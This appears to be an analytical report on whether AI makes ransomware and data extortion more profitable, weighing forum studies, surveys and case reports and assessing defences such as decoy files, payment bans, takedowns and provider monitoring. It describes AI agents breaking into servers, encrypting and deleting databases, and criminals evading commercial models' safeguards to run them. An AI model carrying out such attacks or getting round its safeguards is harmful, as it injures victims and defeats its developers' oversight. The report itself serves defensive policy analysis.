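CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026) reports that the security firm Halcyon counted 38 posts about AI tools on criminal forums, markets and chat channels in December 2025, and 1,486 in February 2026. Sellers evidently expected demand, but the count covers posts rather than sales, so it isn't clear evidence of a boom. Hughes and colleagues noticed a rise in obvious scams in 2026, mostly by people pretending to resell access to Claude.

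Distrust could also make mainstream models more attractive. If four out of five sellers cheat, buyers pay an average of $500 for each $100 job that gets done, so using a model saves money if it costs less than that. A criminal who rents a model from an honest company, or runs an open-weight one, relies on fewer strangers. One person running a whole business with agents would avoid paying partners and lose much less money to dishonest ones. This is a reason to take the Stand-Alone Complex seriously, even though there is little sign of it on the forums so far.

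### Do criminals innovate only when their income falls?

Lyne and MacColl, writing for RUSI, argue that criminals innovate mainly when their income falls. This would also explain why AI has changed so little. In their view, most cybercriminals are followers, and a group whose phishing emails still work has little reason to try anything else.

If they are right, ransomware groups now have a motive. Ransom payments fell by more than a quarter in 2024 and barely changed in 2025. By mid-2026, a record share of companies were refusing to pay to keep stolen data from being published.

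Some groups have responded as the argument predicts. DragonForce launched a data analysis service in August 2025 that, according to SC Magazine UK, uses AI to turn stolen files into material for pressuring victims. *Ransomware Uses AI to Amp Up Negotiations* (Uren, 2026) names FulcrumSec, a group that appeared around September 2025, as a leading example of extortionists who use AI to gain leverage over victims.

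But models also became cheaper and better during this period, so the timing doesn't show whether lower income or better technology was responsible. The forums provide a better test, with mixed results. Spammers used models to publish more after their advertising income fell, as Lyne and MacColl would expect. But coding assistants spread through the forums in early 2026, soon after better models came out and at the same time as they spread among honest programmers, so falling income isn't needed to explain their spread.

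Fraudsters also adopted AI while their total income apparently rose. Losses reported to the FBI grew from $16.6 billion in 2024 to $20.9 billion in 2025. Sundriyal and colleagues cite more than 22,000 complaints in 2025 about fraud involving AI, with losses of over $893 million, about 4% of the total. Individual fraudsters may still have been earning less, since the totals don't show how many people shared the money.

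Lyne and MacColl's own history also includes an exception, since one of their six reasons for the rise of ransomware is cryptocurrency, a new technology that made it much easier to collect payments.

A narrower version of their argument fits the evidence better. Criminals readily adopt tools that make their existing work easier, but they seldom change their whole business while it is still profitable. For a ransomware group, using a model to read files it has already stolen is a small change. Blackmailing thousands of private individuals would be a new business with different victims and much smaller payments, so a group would probably need a stronger reason to try it.

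Lyne and MacColl expect AI to affect ransomware first by helping criminals exploit stolen data, and then by helping them make money from their huge backlog of it. The criminals have already paid for the break-ins that produced this backlog, so a new extortion attempt only has to cover the cost of reading the files, contacting victims and collecting payment. However, some of the secrets will have lost their value, and victims who refused to pay once may well refuse again.

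### What the forums can't show

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and deliberately focused on the wider underground rather than serious organised crime. They don't mention reading stolen files among the uses they found. That isn't surprising, because few members of an open forum are likely to have a company's stolen files.

Dupont and colleagues provide a partial check, because their study included forums that vet their members. They read 163 threads written between January and July 2025 on 21 forums. About 45% of the threads came from XSS and Exploit, two of the more exclusive forums, and they rated 32% of the conversations as technically expert. But they concluded that criminals were still at the stage of curious experimentation. Some members discussed agents that could negotiate with ransomware victims without supervision. Others worried that AI companies monitored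 what they typed and cooperated with the police.

Inexperience therefore doesn't fully explain the lack of adoption on open forums. But this study ended before coding assistants became widespread in 2026, and skilled criminals may keep their best methods to themselves. Some of the people posting may also have been undercover security researchers.

Hughes and colleagues argue that if a method worked well, somebody would probably sell it or write a guide to it. This is a good argument about tools and services, which need customers. DragonForce announced its analysis service on a criminal forum, presumably to attract them. The argument is weaker for methods that a gang uses only on its own victims, since publicity would attract competitors and police. The Gentlemen's discussions about using models to search stolen data became public only because of a leak.

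Finding no mention of a kit for tailored blackmail on the forums is fairly good evidence that nobody is openly selling one, but weak evidence about what established gangs do in private. An example with invented percentages shows why. Suppose there is a 50% chance that criminals are already using some new method. If they need customers for it, there might be a 90% chance that it would come up on the forums, so finding no mention would reduce the 50% to about 9%. If a gang uses the method privately, the chance of a mention might be only 20%, and finding none would reduce the 50% to just about 44%.

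## What do recorded attacks show?

Gangs can keep their methods off the forums, but their attacks leave traces on victims' machines and sometimes on the gangs' own. In the second half of 2026, security firms described several ransomware attacks in which AI agents did part of the work. The reports describe the agents in detail but include almost nothing about what the criminals earned.

### An attack that payment could not undo

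On 1 July 2026, the cloud security firm Sysdig described an attacker it called JADEPUFFER. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) presents the attack as the first documented case of a language model running a whole extortion operation. The agent got into one server, searched it for passwords and keys, and then attacked a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records there, left a ransom note and deleted entire databases. When a login it had created failed, it found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds, faster than a person could have written the new code.

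People still had to set up the agent and the servers it reported to. The agent also used a database administrator's password that Sysdig never saw it find. A person may have supplied the password and chosen the victim. Sysdig couldn't see the agent's instructions, so the claim that a model ran everything applies to the attack but not the preparation.

The attack was badly botched as a way to make money. The agent created a random encryption key, displayed it once and never saved it, so Clark concludes that the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The Bitcoin address in the ransom note is a standard example from programmers' manuals, and the model may have reproduced it from its training data. The address belongs to a working wallet that has received about 46 bitcoins over the years, but Sysdig can't tell whether the attacker controls it, so any ransom might have gone to someone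 else.

Clark writes that an attacker who runs an agent on stolen access to a model pays close to nothing. Even at full price, the model would probably have been cheap in this attack. The agent ran more than 600 pieces of code. If the model read 50,000 tokens for each, it read about 30 million in total, which would cost $3 to $15 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and $300 with GPT-6 Astra. Losing a single ransom because of the missing key would have cost the attacker far more.

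*JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker later returned to the first server with new ransomware aimed at the files of trained AI models. Sysdig estimates that retraining a lost model costs $75,000 to $500,000, which is a rough limit on what its owner would pay to get it back. This time the encryption method would normally let the attacker keep a working key. But the software could not copy data and the attacker had no leak site, so the attacker could demand payment only for restoring the files.

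The first server may have been a decoy. Clark mentions text planted for the attacker to find, and the server was still vulnerable to the same attack when JADEPUFFER came back. Brandefense (2026), another security firm, notes that the case is known only from one company's report and that no government agency has confirmed it.

### Agents inside the victim's network

Aur0ra, a double-extortion group that appeared in April 2026, divided its work between people and agents. *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* (Markovic, 2026) describes records of the group's agents that the security firm Sophos recovered in late August. People broke into the networks and gave the agents logins, targets and goals. The agents then mapped the networks, searched files and backups for passwords, and moved from machine to machine with little help. People later deployed the ransomware.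 The agents ran on commercial models, and the attackers evaded the models' safeguards.

The agents gained administrator control in some networks, and three of those victims later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. Victims named there have usually refused to pay, so these three attacks may have earned nothing. The security firm Vali Cyber reports that one Aur0ra affiliate broke into more than 20 organisations in nine countries, and only four of those organisations appeared on the site. Some of the others may have paid, but some attacks may have failed before the affiliate could demand payment.

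The evidence for the 3AM group's use of AI is less direct. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes how an affiliate broke into a group of UK schools and linked separate networks to reach more of them. The attacker's timing led Bitdefender, the security firm that investigated, to suspect that a model was involved. When a command failed, the attacker ran a new version 40 to 101 seconds later, regardless of how much of it had changed, but took several minutes to move on to a new task. Baciu interprets this to mean that a person chose each task and a model handled the retries.

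Bitdefender never had access to the attacker's computer, so it can't tell which model the attacker used or whether a person was copying text to and from a chatbot. In the part of the attack that Baciu analyses most closely, the model saved only about 36 minutes, assuming each of nine retries took about one minute instead of five.

Marchive (2026) reports in *Ransomware : un affidé Rhysida s'est également mis à l'IA* that an affiliate of the Rhysida group has begun using AI to carry out attacks, and adds Rhysida to a growing list of ransomware brands with such affiliates. The list shows that the practice is spreading, but not how many attacks involve AI, because a brand is listed even if only one of its affiliates uses AI.

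### Faster work or a new source of income?

JADEPUFFER, Aur0ra and 3AM used agents for established kinds of extortion. JADEPUFFER's second campaign comes closest to something new because it targeted files that are unusually expensive to replace, though ransomware groups have always tried to encrypt what victims need most.

Carlini and colleagues expected language models' ability to read stolen documents to change extortion. Aur0ra's agents read such documents, but they were looking for passwords that would get them further into the network, not secrets to use against the victim. The 2025 case in which a criminal had Claude analyse victims' finances and the legal analyses that some groups now send are better examples of the predicted change.

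Faster work could still raise a group's income by letting it attack more victims. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* reports that some hackers are launching so many attacks with AI that they are too busy to collect the ransoms. This is consistent with people still doing the negotiating, though criminals have reasons to exaggerate how busy they are.

Insurance claims provide another test. If models were making stolen data much more valuable, more criminals should be skipping encryption and threatening only to publish. Resilience's *2026 Midyear Cyber Risk Report* (2026), which uses the insurer's own claims, puts data-only extortion at 49% of extortion claims in early 2025 and 65% later that year. But its share was 57.6% for 2025 as a whole and only 46.4% in the first half of 2026. Double extortion rose from 29.4% to 46.4% between the same two periods.

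Criminals were returning to encryption while language models were getting better at reading files. The number of cases is probably small, since the 2026 percentages are exactly what 28 cases would produce. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with a boom in charging victims to keep stolen data private.

### Are schools cheaper to attack, or were they always easy?

The attack on the British schools relied mostly on tools built into Windows, and Baciu found nothing new among the other tools. JADEPUFFER's attack on the database server used weaknesses that had been public for about five years. A skilled person could have carried out either attack without an agent, so the victims were already easy targets.

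An easy target can still be unprofitable if it has little money. Suppose one school in 20 would pay a $20,000 ransom, so a criminal would collect an average of $1,000 per school attacked. If each attack takes 30 hours of work at $50 an hour, the criminal loses $500 per school. If an AI agent cuts the work to 10 hours, the criminal makes $500 per school, even though the schools are no easier to break into than before.

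To find out whether this is happening, investigators would need to know how many hours attacks take with and without agents. In the 3AM case, linking the networks was fiddly, repetitive work that let the affiliate reach several schools from one break-in. If a model made that work quick enough to be worth doing, the affiliate gained victims with little extra effort. Clark argues more broadly that agents can try every old software flaw at almost no cost, which would make neglected systems everywhere more exposed. One attack on a neglected server isn't enough evidence that this has begun.

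Surveys so far fit the older explanation better. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* covers 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware. Half of the attacks began with malicious email or phishing, while the share that began with a software flaw fell from 32% to 18%. Organisations with 100 to 250 employees fell further behind larger ones at stopping attackers before they encrypted any files. That suggests weak defences, though it doesn't rule out cheaper attacks.

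Median ransom demands also fell, as one would expect if criminals were moving to smaller victims. But in Coveware's figures, larger companies made up a growing share of cases in the second quarter of 2026. The Sophos survey also leaves out organisations with fewer than 100 employees, which cheaper attacks would affect most.

### What does "84% of ransomware attacks" mean?

Surveys have produced much larger claims about AI and ransomware. In October 2026, CBS News ran the headline *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds*. The figure comes from Semperis' *Ransomware Risk Report*, which is based on a survey of 1,200 IT and security staff at organisations that had suffered at least one successful attack. An attack counted towards the 84% if it "weaponized AI in some way".

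In the same survey, 40% of respondents reported an AI-based ransomware attack, and 44% said attackers had exploited their organisation's AI systems. These add up to the headline figure of 84%, which may be a coincidence. But if Semperis added them together, more than half of that figure consists of attacks on AI systems, which criminals can carry out without using AI themselves.

The respondents also had little way of knowing what tools the criminals used. Bitdefender could not confirm that a model was involved in the 3AM attack even with detailed records, and an IT manager restoring a network after an attack usually has less information.

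The survey's payment rate is also much higher than Coveware's. *Ransomware pressure now reaches employees' homes and families* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 59% of respondents said their organisation had paid a ransom, while Coveware's overall payment rate was below 23% by mid-2026. Coveware's clients aren't typical victims either, but a gap this large is a reason not to apply Semperis' percentages to ransomware victims in general.

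### Eight groups and a withdrawn paper

An earlier claim of about 80% had even weaker support. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025), examined 2,811 ransomware attacks from 2023 and 2024. It attributed 2,272 of them (80.83%) to groups that used AI.

The paper lists eight groups, and their attacks add up to exactly 2,272. It therefore counted every attack by a listed group, without checking each one for signs of AI. Removing one group, LockBit, from the list would have cut the share to 52%. By the same method, every Rhysida attack would count as an AI attack because of the single affiliate that Marchive describes.

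The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak for some of them. For Akira, which accounted for 314 attacks, the source was a web page predicting that the group would start AI-driven attacks in 2025. The paper also gives WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of AI-powered attacks, although these 2017 programs spread by following fixed instructions.

MIT Sloan withdrew the paper after security researchers criticised it. Kevin Beaumont called the findings almost complete nonsense, and Marcus Hutchins mocked the methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont argued that companies that investigate attacks still see criminals get in by familiar means such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*. MIT said a revised version was coming, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading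 picture*.

Other published shares are lower, mainly because they measure different things. *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (Palmer, 2026) reports on a survey by the security firm Proofpoint. IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026) covers breaches at 602 organisations and isn't limited to ransomware.

| Published figure | What it counts |
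|---|---|
| 84% (Semperis) | Victims who said the attack had "weaponized AI in some way" |
| 81% (Siegel and colleagues) | All attacks by eight groups believed to use AI |
| 65% (Palmer) | Victims who said AI had made the attack more effective |
| About 25% (IBM) | Malicious breaches of any kind that were AI-enabled |
| None (Resilience) | Insured losses from AI-specific attacks in the first half of 2026 |

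None of these figures measures how much extra money AI brought in. Proofpoint's own strategy chief, Ryan Kalember, said AI "hasn't fundamentally changed ransomware" but had improved the attacks that lead to it (Greenberg, 2026, *AI Enhanced Two Thirds of Ransomware Attacks*).

### What an insurer paid for

The insurer Resilience has a financial reason to find out what causes its losses. It found no claim in the first half of 2026 that involved a fully automated attack or a software flaw discovered by a leading AI model. Its clients are mostly large companies, with average revenue of about $2 billion, so its claims can't show what happens to small firms. Those six months also ended before Sophos and Bitdefender published their reports on Aur0ra and 3AM.

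Resilience thinks AI's clearest effect has been to make deception more convincing. Phishing and similar tricks caused 17.7% of its losses in the first half of 2024 and 85.3% two years later. Total losses shrank in the meantime, largely because attacks on suppliers caused far fewer losses, so the almost fivefold rise in share does not mean an equal rise in losses from deception.

Multiplying the number of claims, the share with a loss and the average loss gives total losses of about $2.6 million per 100 policies in early 2024 and $730,000 in early 2026. Losses from deception therefore rose by roughly a third, from about $470,000 to $630,000 per 100 policies. AI may have contributed to that rise, but the claims don't show how many of the deceptive messages a model wrote.

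In one case that did involve AI, criminals used cloned voices to impersonate a chief executive and a lawyer in an online meeting and persuaded a finance chief to send them money. The bank recovered all the money.

### Which attackers get noticed

Nearly all the detailed reports come from firms that sell protection. Clark recommends the kind of monitoring that Sysdig sells. Semperis, which sells protection for the systems that manage employees' logins, highlights in its survey that 87% of attacks compromised such systems. Two of the four people who wrote the MIT paper worked for a security company, Safe Security.

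A firm's commercial interest is more likely to affect which cases it publishes and whether it calls them the first of their kind. It doesn't make the technical evidence false. Sophos had the Aur0ra attackers' own records, and Baciu clearly labels his account of how the person and the model shared the work as an interpretation. Several reports can also rest on the same evidence. Two other firms published analyses of Aur0ra's use of AI, but both apparently worked from the same exposed server.

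Investigators also mostly see careless criminals. Aur0ra's attackers left records where outsiders could find them, and JADEPUFFER's code was full of comments explaining what it was doing. Suppose 100 criminals use agents and 20 of them are careless. If investigators notice half of the careless ones and one in 40 of the others, they will record 12 cases, 10 of them careless. Their reports would leave out most of the criminals who use agents and make the group look more careless than it is. So security firms may overstate the importance of the cases they find and miss most of the others.

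Criminals' costs and earnings are even harder to see. An investigator can study the victim's computers, but the AI company has the bill for the criminal's use of its model, and there is no such bill if he runs an open-weight model on his own machine. Ransoms often stay secret because victims don't want anyone to know they paid. Outsiders learned that Karakurt's negotiator earned 10% of each ransom only because the United States prosecuted him.

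## What could make these attacks unprofitable again?

Defenders can try to change any term in the attacker's profit formula, but some changes reduce the profit much more than others. In the earlier invented example, 1% of victims pay, the attacker keeps $1,000 from each payment, a model reads each victim's files for $2, and the fixed cost is $40,000. With 10,000 victims, the attacker's profit is $40,000. The table shows how that profit changes if defenders halve one source of income or double one cost.

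| Change | Defences that might cause it | Attacker's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Half as many victims pay | Payment bans, advice to victims | −$10,000 |
| The attacker keeps half as much per payment | Storing less data, seizing ransoms | −$10,000 |
| The cost per victim doubles to $4 | False documents, safeguards on models | $20,000 |
| The fixed cost doubles to $80,000 | Repairing simple flaws first | $0 |
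| There are half as many victims | Faster updates, fewer unused programs | $0 |

Doubling the cost per victim reduces the attacker's profit the least because reading is already so cheap. It would matter more to an attacker who also spends a lot on contacting victims and collecting payment.

### Leaving less to read

Old files used to be fairly safe because thieves didn't have time to read them all. A thief with ten years of somebody's email might search it for the word "password" and skim a little of the rest. A model can read all of it for a few dollars, so each message a person keeps adds to what a thief could use against them.

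Deleting files lowers the attacker's costs as well as his income, because he has less to read. Suppose the average victim brings in $10, reading the files costs $2, and breaking in and making contact cost another $5, leaving a profit of $3. If people delete four-fifths of their files and the secrets are spread evenly, income falls to $2 and the cost of reading falls to 40 cents. The other $5 stays the same, so the attacker loses $3.40 per victim. Without that $5, he would still make $1.60. Deleting the most sensitive files first works better, because it cuts his income while leaving him nearly as much to read.

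A model can help find those files. In the Enron test, models found about twice as many passwords as the kind of scanner companies use on their own data. A company would pay the same $175 to $875 as a thief to have a model read the text in 700 gigabytes of files. Staff would still have to decide what to delete, and the law requires companies to keep some records for years.

Some precautions are almost free. Criminals look for a victim's insurance policy to see how much an insurer would cover, so a company can keep the policy off its network. It can also encrypt records that it must keep but rarely opens, and store the key elsewhere. Encryption helps less with files in daily use, because an attacker who controls a computer can read whatever its owner opens.

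The people with the most to lose from a leak often can't delete the data themselves. Vastaamo held its patients' therapy notes, and the patients suffered most of the harm when the notes leaked. A company that bears only part of the harm has too little reason to pay for protection. *On the Economics of Ransomware* describes a similar problem with backups, showing in numerical examples that organisations can deter attackers by investing in them together. A single company hardly changes an attacker's average earnings by keeping backups or deleting email.

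Defenders can also try to detect malware while it is reading a victim's files. Carlini and colleagues point out that some security software looks for programs that rewrite many files at once, a sign of encryption. Malware that only reads and copies files would not trigger it. They suggest also looking for programs that search a device for personal information or run a language model on it. An attacker who can't run a model on the device has to copy the files out first, which is slower and easier to notice. Sending 700 gigabytes over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes almost 16 hours.

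### Planting false documents

Defenders can also plant fake files that look valuable. Suppose a model finds damaging secrets in 20 of 1,000 mailboxes, and another 100 mailboxes contain convincing fakes. The attacker now has 120 people to contact, and only 20 have a reason to pay. If each contact costs $15, the cost per real secret rises from $15 to $90. Suppose one in ten people with a real secret pays $577, the average in the sextortion study. Each real secret is then worth about $58, which is less than the $90 cost, so the fakes would make the scheme unprofitable.

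But if a model handles each contact for $2, each real secret costs the attacker only $12, and the scheme is still profitable. False documents make it unprofitable only when dealing with victims is expensive.

An invented scandal is also dangerous to the company that plants it. If a criminal publishes a fake memo about tax fraud, the company has to convince everyone that it wrote the memo as a trap. Fake passwords are safer, and they can alert the company when a thief tries one, though they waste little of his time because he can test them automatically.

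Decoys attract automated attackers. VulnCheck's decoy copies of OpenEMR drew attacks within a day, and the first server that JADEPUFFER broke into contained planted text. But those cases involved break-ins, which are a different task from searching a mailbox for secrets. A model that reads the whole mailbox might notice that only one message mentions a supposed affair, so a good fake needs several messages that fit together. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could craft material to mislead a defender's model, and an attacker's model presumably has the same weakness.

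### Should governments ban ransom payments?

A ban on ransom payments is meant to reduce the chance of payment to zero for the organisations it covers. If they obey, it works no matter what the criminals find. A hospital covered by the ban can't lawfully pay any ransom, whether $50,000 or $5 million, so the criminals gain nothing by studying its files.

The UK is preparing such a ban. The government consulted on it in early 2025 and received 273 responses, according to the security minister (Jarvis, 2025). *Assessing UK Ransomware Policy* (MacColl, Mott and Ellis, 2025) called the proposals arguably the most consequential step any national government had taken against ransomware. On 3 December 2026 the government confirmed that it would forbid payments by public bodies, such as schools, councils and hospitals, and by operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations. The ban is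 not yet law. It will form part of the National Security Bill, according to the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026).

Other organisations can still pay ransoms. Medium-sized and large ones will have to report an attack within 72 hours of discovering it and again after 28 days, according to *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* (Martin, 2026). An earlier plan would have made victims tell officials before paying, so that the government could block payments that broke sanctions. That plan isn't in the announcement, and victims will now disclose payments only after making them.

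Supporters of a ban on ransom payments argue that ransoms sustain the business and that ending them would remove the main motive for attacks. A ban may also simplify the response to an attack. North Carolina forbids its public bodies to pay, and an official there told Government Technology that with negotiation "off the table", victims and the state's response team can concentrate on restoring services.

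The main objection to banning ransom payments is that some victims can't recover without paying. Tech Monitor cites a finding by the backup company Datto that three-quarters of businesses think a ransomware attack would threaten their survival. The objection is strong when a company needs to buy back its only copy of its files. It is much weaker for data-only extortion, where the company still has its files and is paying for a promise it can't check.

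Opponents also doubt that a partial ban would deter anyone. Suppose a group attacks 100 organisations at a cost of $10,000 each, and 15 of them pay $150,000. Its profit is $1.25 million. If a ban covers 20 of the 100 and they all obey, about 12 organisations pay and the group still makes $800,000. It could raise that to $1 million by not attacking the covered organisations, if it can identify them before spending $10,000 on each. Schools and hospitals are easy to identify. But the UK government won't publish a full list of critical infrastructure, and Martin reports that a spokesperson did not answer when asked how the ban would deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is covered.

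If criminals can tell which organisations won't pay, they may attack others instead. A specialist quoted in ITPro's *Ransomware payments are banned in the public sector* expects attacks to move to sectors outside the ban, which is not yet law despite the headline. Criminals could also demand money from the people whose data the organisation holds, as Vastaamo's attacker did when the company refused to pay.

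The United States has limited experience with bans on ransom payments. StateScoop reports that North Carolina's ban covers the whole public sector, while Florida's leaves out schools and universities. Tech Monitor calls the early evidence from the two states "not encouraging". Government Technology's *banning ransomware payments brings new challenges* notes that a nationwide ban covering companies as well as public bodies would reach further. It also reports that Jen Ellis, co-chair of the Ransomware Task Force, thinks standalone state bans are unlikely to have a big impact. Her view is plausible, because a ban on one state's public bodies barely changes the average income from attacking American organisations. For the same reason, the UK's partial ban will probably have a modest effect on groups that attack worldwide.

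Enforcement will matter too. A RUSI text republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) notes that the government had not said how it would enforce the ban on ransom payments or whether it would punish those who paid. It also mentions the concern that a ban would make victims suffer twice. A body that secretly breaks the law by paying a ransom gives the criminals something else to blackmail it with.

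### Fewer payments without a ban

Most ransomware victims already refuse to pay. Chainalysis figures in Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* show that the share who pay fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. Chainalysis attributes the decline partly to better incident response and closer attention from regulators, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*.

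However, the criminals' total income fell by only 8% in 2025. The figures, combined with the 50% rise in claimed attacks, imply that about a third fewer victims paid, but that the average payment rose by about a third. (If Chainalysis divides payments by claimed attacks, reposted and invented victims would exaggerate the fall in the payment rate.) Advising victims to refuse costs little and seems to work on most of them, but criminals can make up much of the loss by charging the rest more, which reading stolen files could help them do.

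Companies can get advice on extortion from lawyers and incident-response firms. A person threatened with exposure of an affair usually has no adviser and may be afraid to ask for one. Confidential help for individuals might therefore prevent more payments per pound spent than further warnings to large companies.

Reporting laws mainly help the police. They also give companies less reason to pay a ransom, because paying no longer hides the attack from the authorities, though the public may still not find out. Just over 300 UK businesses reported ransomware voluntarily in the past year. Reports under the new duty should show whether the ban changes whom criminals attack, except among small firms, which are exempt and which cheaper attacks would affect most. The government is instead offering small and medium-sized businesses £90 million of support, which is less than £18 for each of the more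 than five million in the UK.

### How long does a takedown last?

Police often can't arrest ransomware criminals, many of whom live in Russia, so they go after the criminals' websites, money and reputations. The most detailed evidence on how long this works comes from booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of booter seizures by American, British and Dutch police.

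In December 2022 the police seized 49 web addresses, which took half of all working booters offline. More than half of the seized sites came back, typically within a day. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20% to 40%, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. In May 2023 the police seized 13 more addresses. All of those sites returned, typically within two days, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

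If a takedown cuts attacks by 30% for six weeks and the police do it once a year, the average annual reduction is only about 3.5%. Sustaining the 30% cut all year would take eight or nine takedowns, each as effective as the first. The second wave suggests that later takedowns may be less effective.

The seizures had more effect on individual sites. Those that came back got 80% to 90% fewer visitors, and some operators left the business. British police also ran fake booters that warned anyone who signed up, which made customers feel less safe. In an earlier campaign that cost only a few thousand pounds, the police bought search adverts telling people in the UK that such attacks are illegal. Attacks on UK targets stopped growing for six months while those elsewhere kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the adverts stopped.

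The evidence from booters only partly applies to extortion, because booters need customers to find them, while extortionists choose their victims. But ransomware groups need affiliates, and the police action against LockBit in February 2024 drove many away. Dark Reading's *How Law Enforcement's Ransomware Strategies Are Evolving* reports that LockBit's monthly attacks in the UK fell by 73%. Other groups took its place. SC Media reports that Qilin's number of victims almost doubled in the month of the takedown. Computer Weekly reports that about a year later, the total number of victims on leak sites over two months was 61% higher than in the same period a year earlier.

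Some affiliates began working independently. That may make takedowns less useful against the attacks that language models make possible, because someone working alone with a model has no brand to damage or partners to frighten.

Action against payments has had mixed results as well. When PayPal closed accounts linked to booters in 2017, the booters' income fell sharply, and they switched to cryptocurrency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Law Enforcement Strikes BlackSuit (Royal) Ransomware, Seizing Funds and Infrastructure* argues that seizing ransoms leaves a gang with less to spend on its next attacks. This should hurt gangs because they have no outside investors.

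Closing a single laundering service probably won't stop criminals from laundering their ransoms elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, about 100 times what ransomware groups received. Police pressure can still make laundering more expensive. If the fee rises from 10% to 20%, the criminal keeps 11% less of every ransom.

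### Can AI companies spot someone reading stolen mail?

AI companies train their models to refuse criminal requests and can close the accounts of people who make them. Hughes and colleagues find that these measures hinder novices, because ways around the safeguards soon stop working. Some forum users sell fake sexual images made with models whose safeguards they have removed. The researchers take this as a sign that most buyers can't make such images themselves, and suggest tracking the images' prices to measure how well safeguards work. But they write that safeguards "cannot deter motivated attackers".

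Scale explains part of the difference between beginners and gangs. Suppose bypassing a safeguard takes $500 worth of someone's time, and the bypass works for a week. That adds $50 per mailbox for a beginner who reads ten that week, and five cents for a gang that reads 10,000.

Using a model to read stolen mail is also hard to recognise as a crime, because lawyers use models to search emails and office workers use them to summarise long conversations. Writing working attack code is much more conspicuous. In the Enron test, the model revealed the affair when the researchers asked it to describe the people an employee wrote to, which could be an innocent request.

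A provider looking for customers who use its model to read stolen mail has the same problem as the criminals, because its targets are also rare. Suppose 100 of its million customers do this, and a detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others. It would flag about 1,090 customers, and only 8% would be criminals. To tell the criminals from the rest, somebody would have to look at private mail belonging to about 1,000 innocent people or their employers. Carlini and colleagues recommend that providers monitor how people use their models, but say the monitoring must protect ordinary users' privacy.

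Misuse is easier to detect when a customer also does something unusual. The criminal in Anthropic's 2025 case used the same agent to break in, sort the data and set the ransoms. An account that reads the mail of hundreds of unrelated people would also stand out.

None of this applies to an open-weight model on a criminal's own machine. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that such models were six to seven months behind the best models on cyber tasks. Reading mail takes less ability than breaking into systems, and the model that found the Enron affair dates from 2024, so current open-weight models can probably do the same. Hughes and colleagues report that forum users found offline models slower and much less useful, and that running them takes substantial hardware. This would not be much of an obstacle for a group that could rent a suitable server. At the 20,000 tokens a second assumed earlier,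 one server would read a mailbox in about six minutes. If the server costs $20 an hour, each mailbox would cost about $2, the same as with a commercial model.

Safeguards are therefore likely to do more against break-ins than against reading. If the best commercial models refuse to write attacks, most criminals have to wait about half a year for an open-weight model of similar ability, which gives defenders time to find and fix flaws.

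### Who protects the users of neglected software?

That time is wasted if nobody makes the repairs. In the browser-extension study, only one developer answered the reports from Carlini and colleagues, who suspect that the extensions are not a priority for the other developers. One extension still took instructions from a web address whose registration had expired, so a stranger could have registered the address and changed what the extension did.

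The company that runs the extension store is better placed to act, because it can check every extension and remove a dangerous one even if the developer never answers. At the current price, estimated earlier at about 21 cents per extension, searching a store with 100,000 small extensions would cost about $21,000.

Checking the results would cost far more. At the study's rate, the model would report 27,000 flaws, and having people check them at the earlier hypothetical price of $50 each would cost $1.35 million. Models that test their own reports could cut most of that cost. The store would also have to be careful about removing programs, because about two-thirds of the reports in the study were wrong, and removing a harmless program hurts its developer and users.

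Much specialised software has no such store. A clinic that uses a little-known program for patient records depends on the program's supplier, or on volunteers who may already have more reports than they can handle. After five months, developers had repaired less than 1% of Project Glasswing's findings. More money for finding flaws would only add to the backlog unless some of it paid for repairs.

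A user can remove an extension they no longer need without waiting for anyone else. Doing so is free and gives an attacker one fewer victim.
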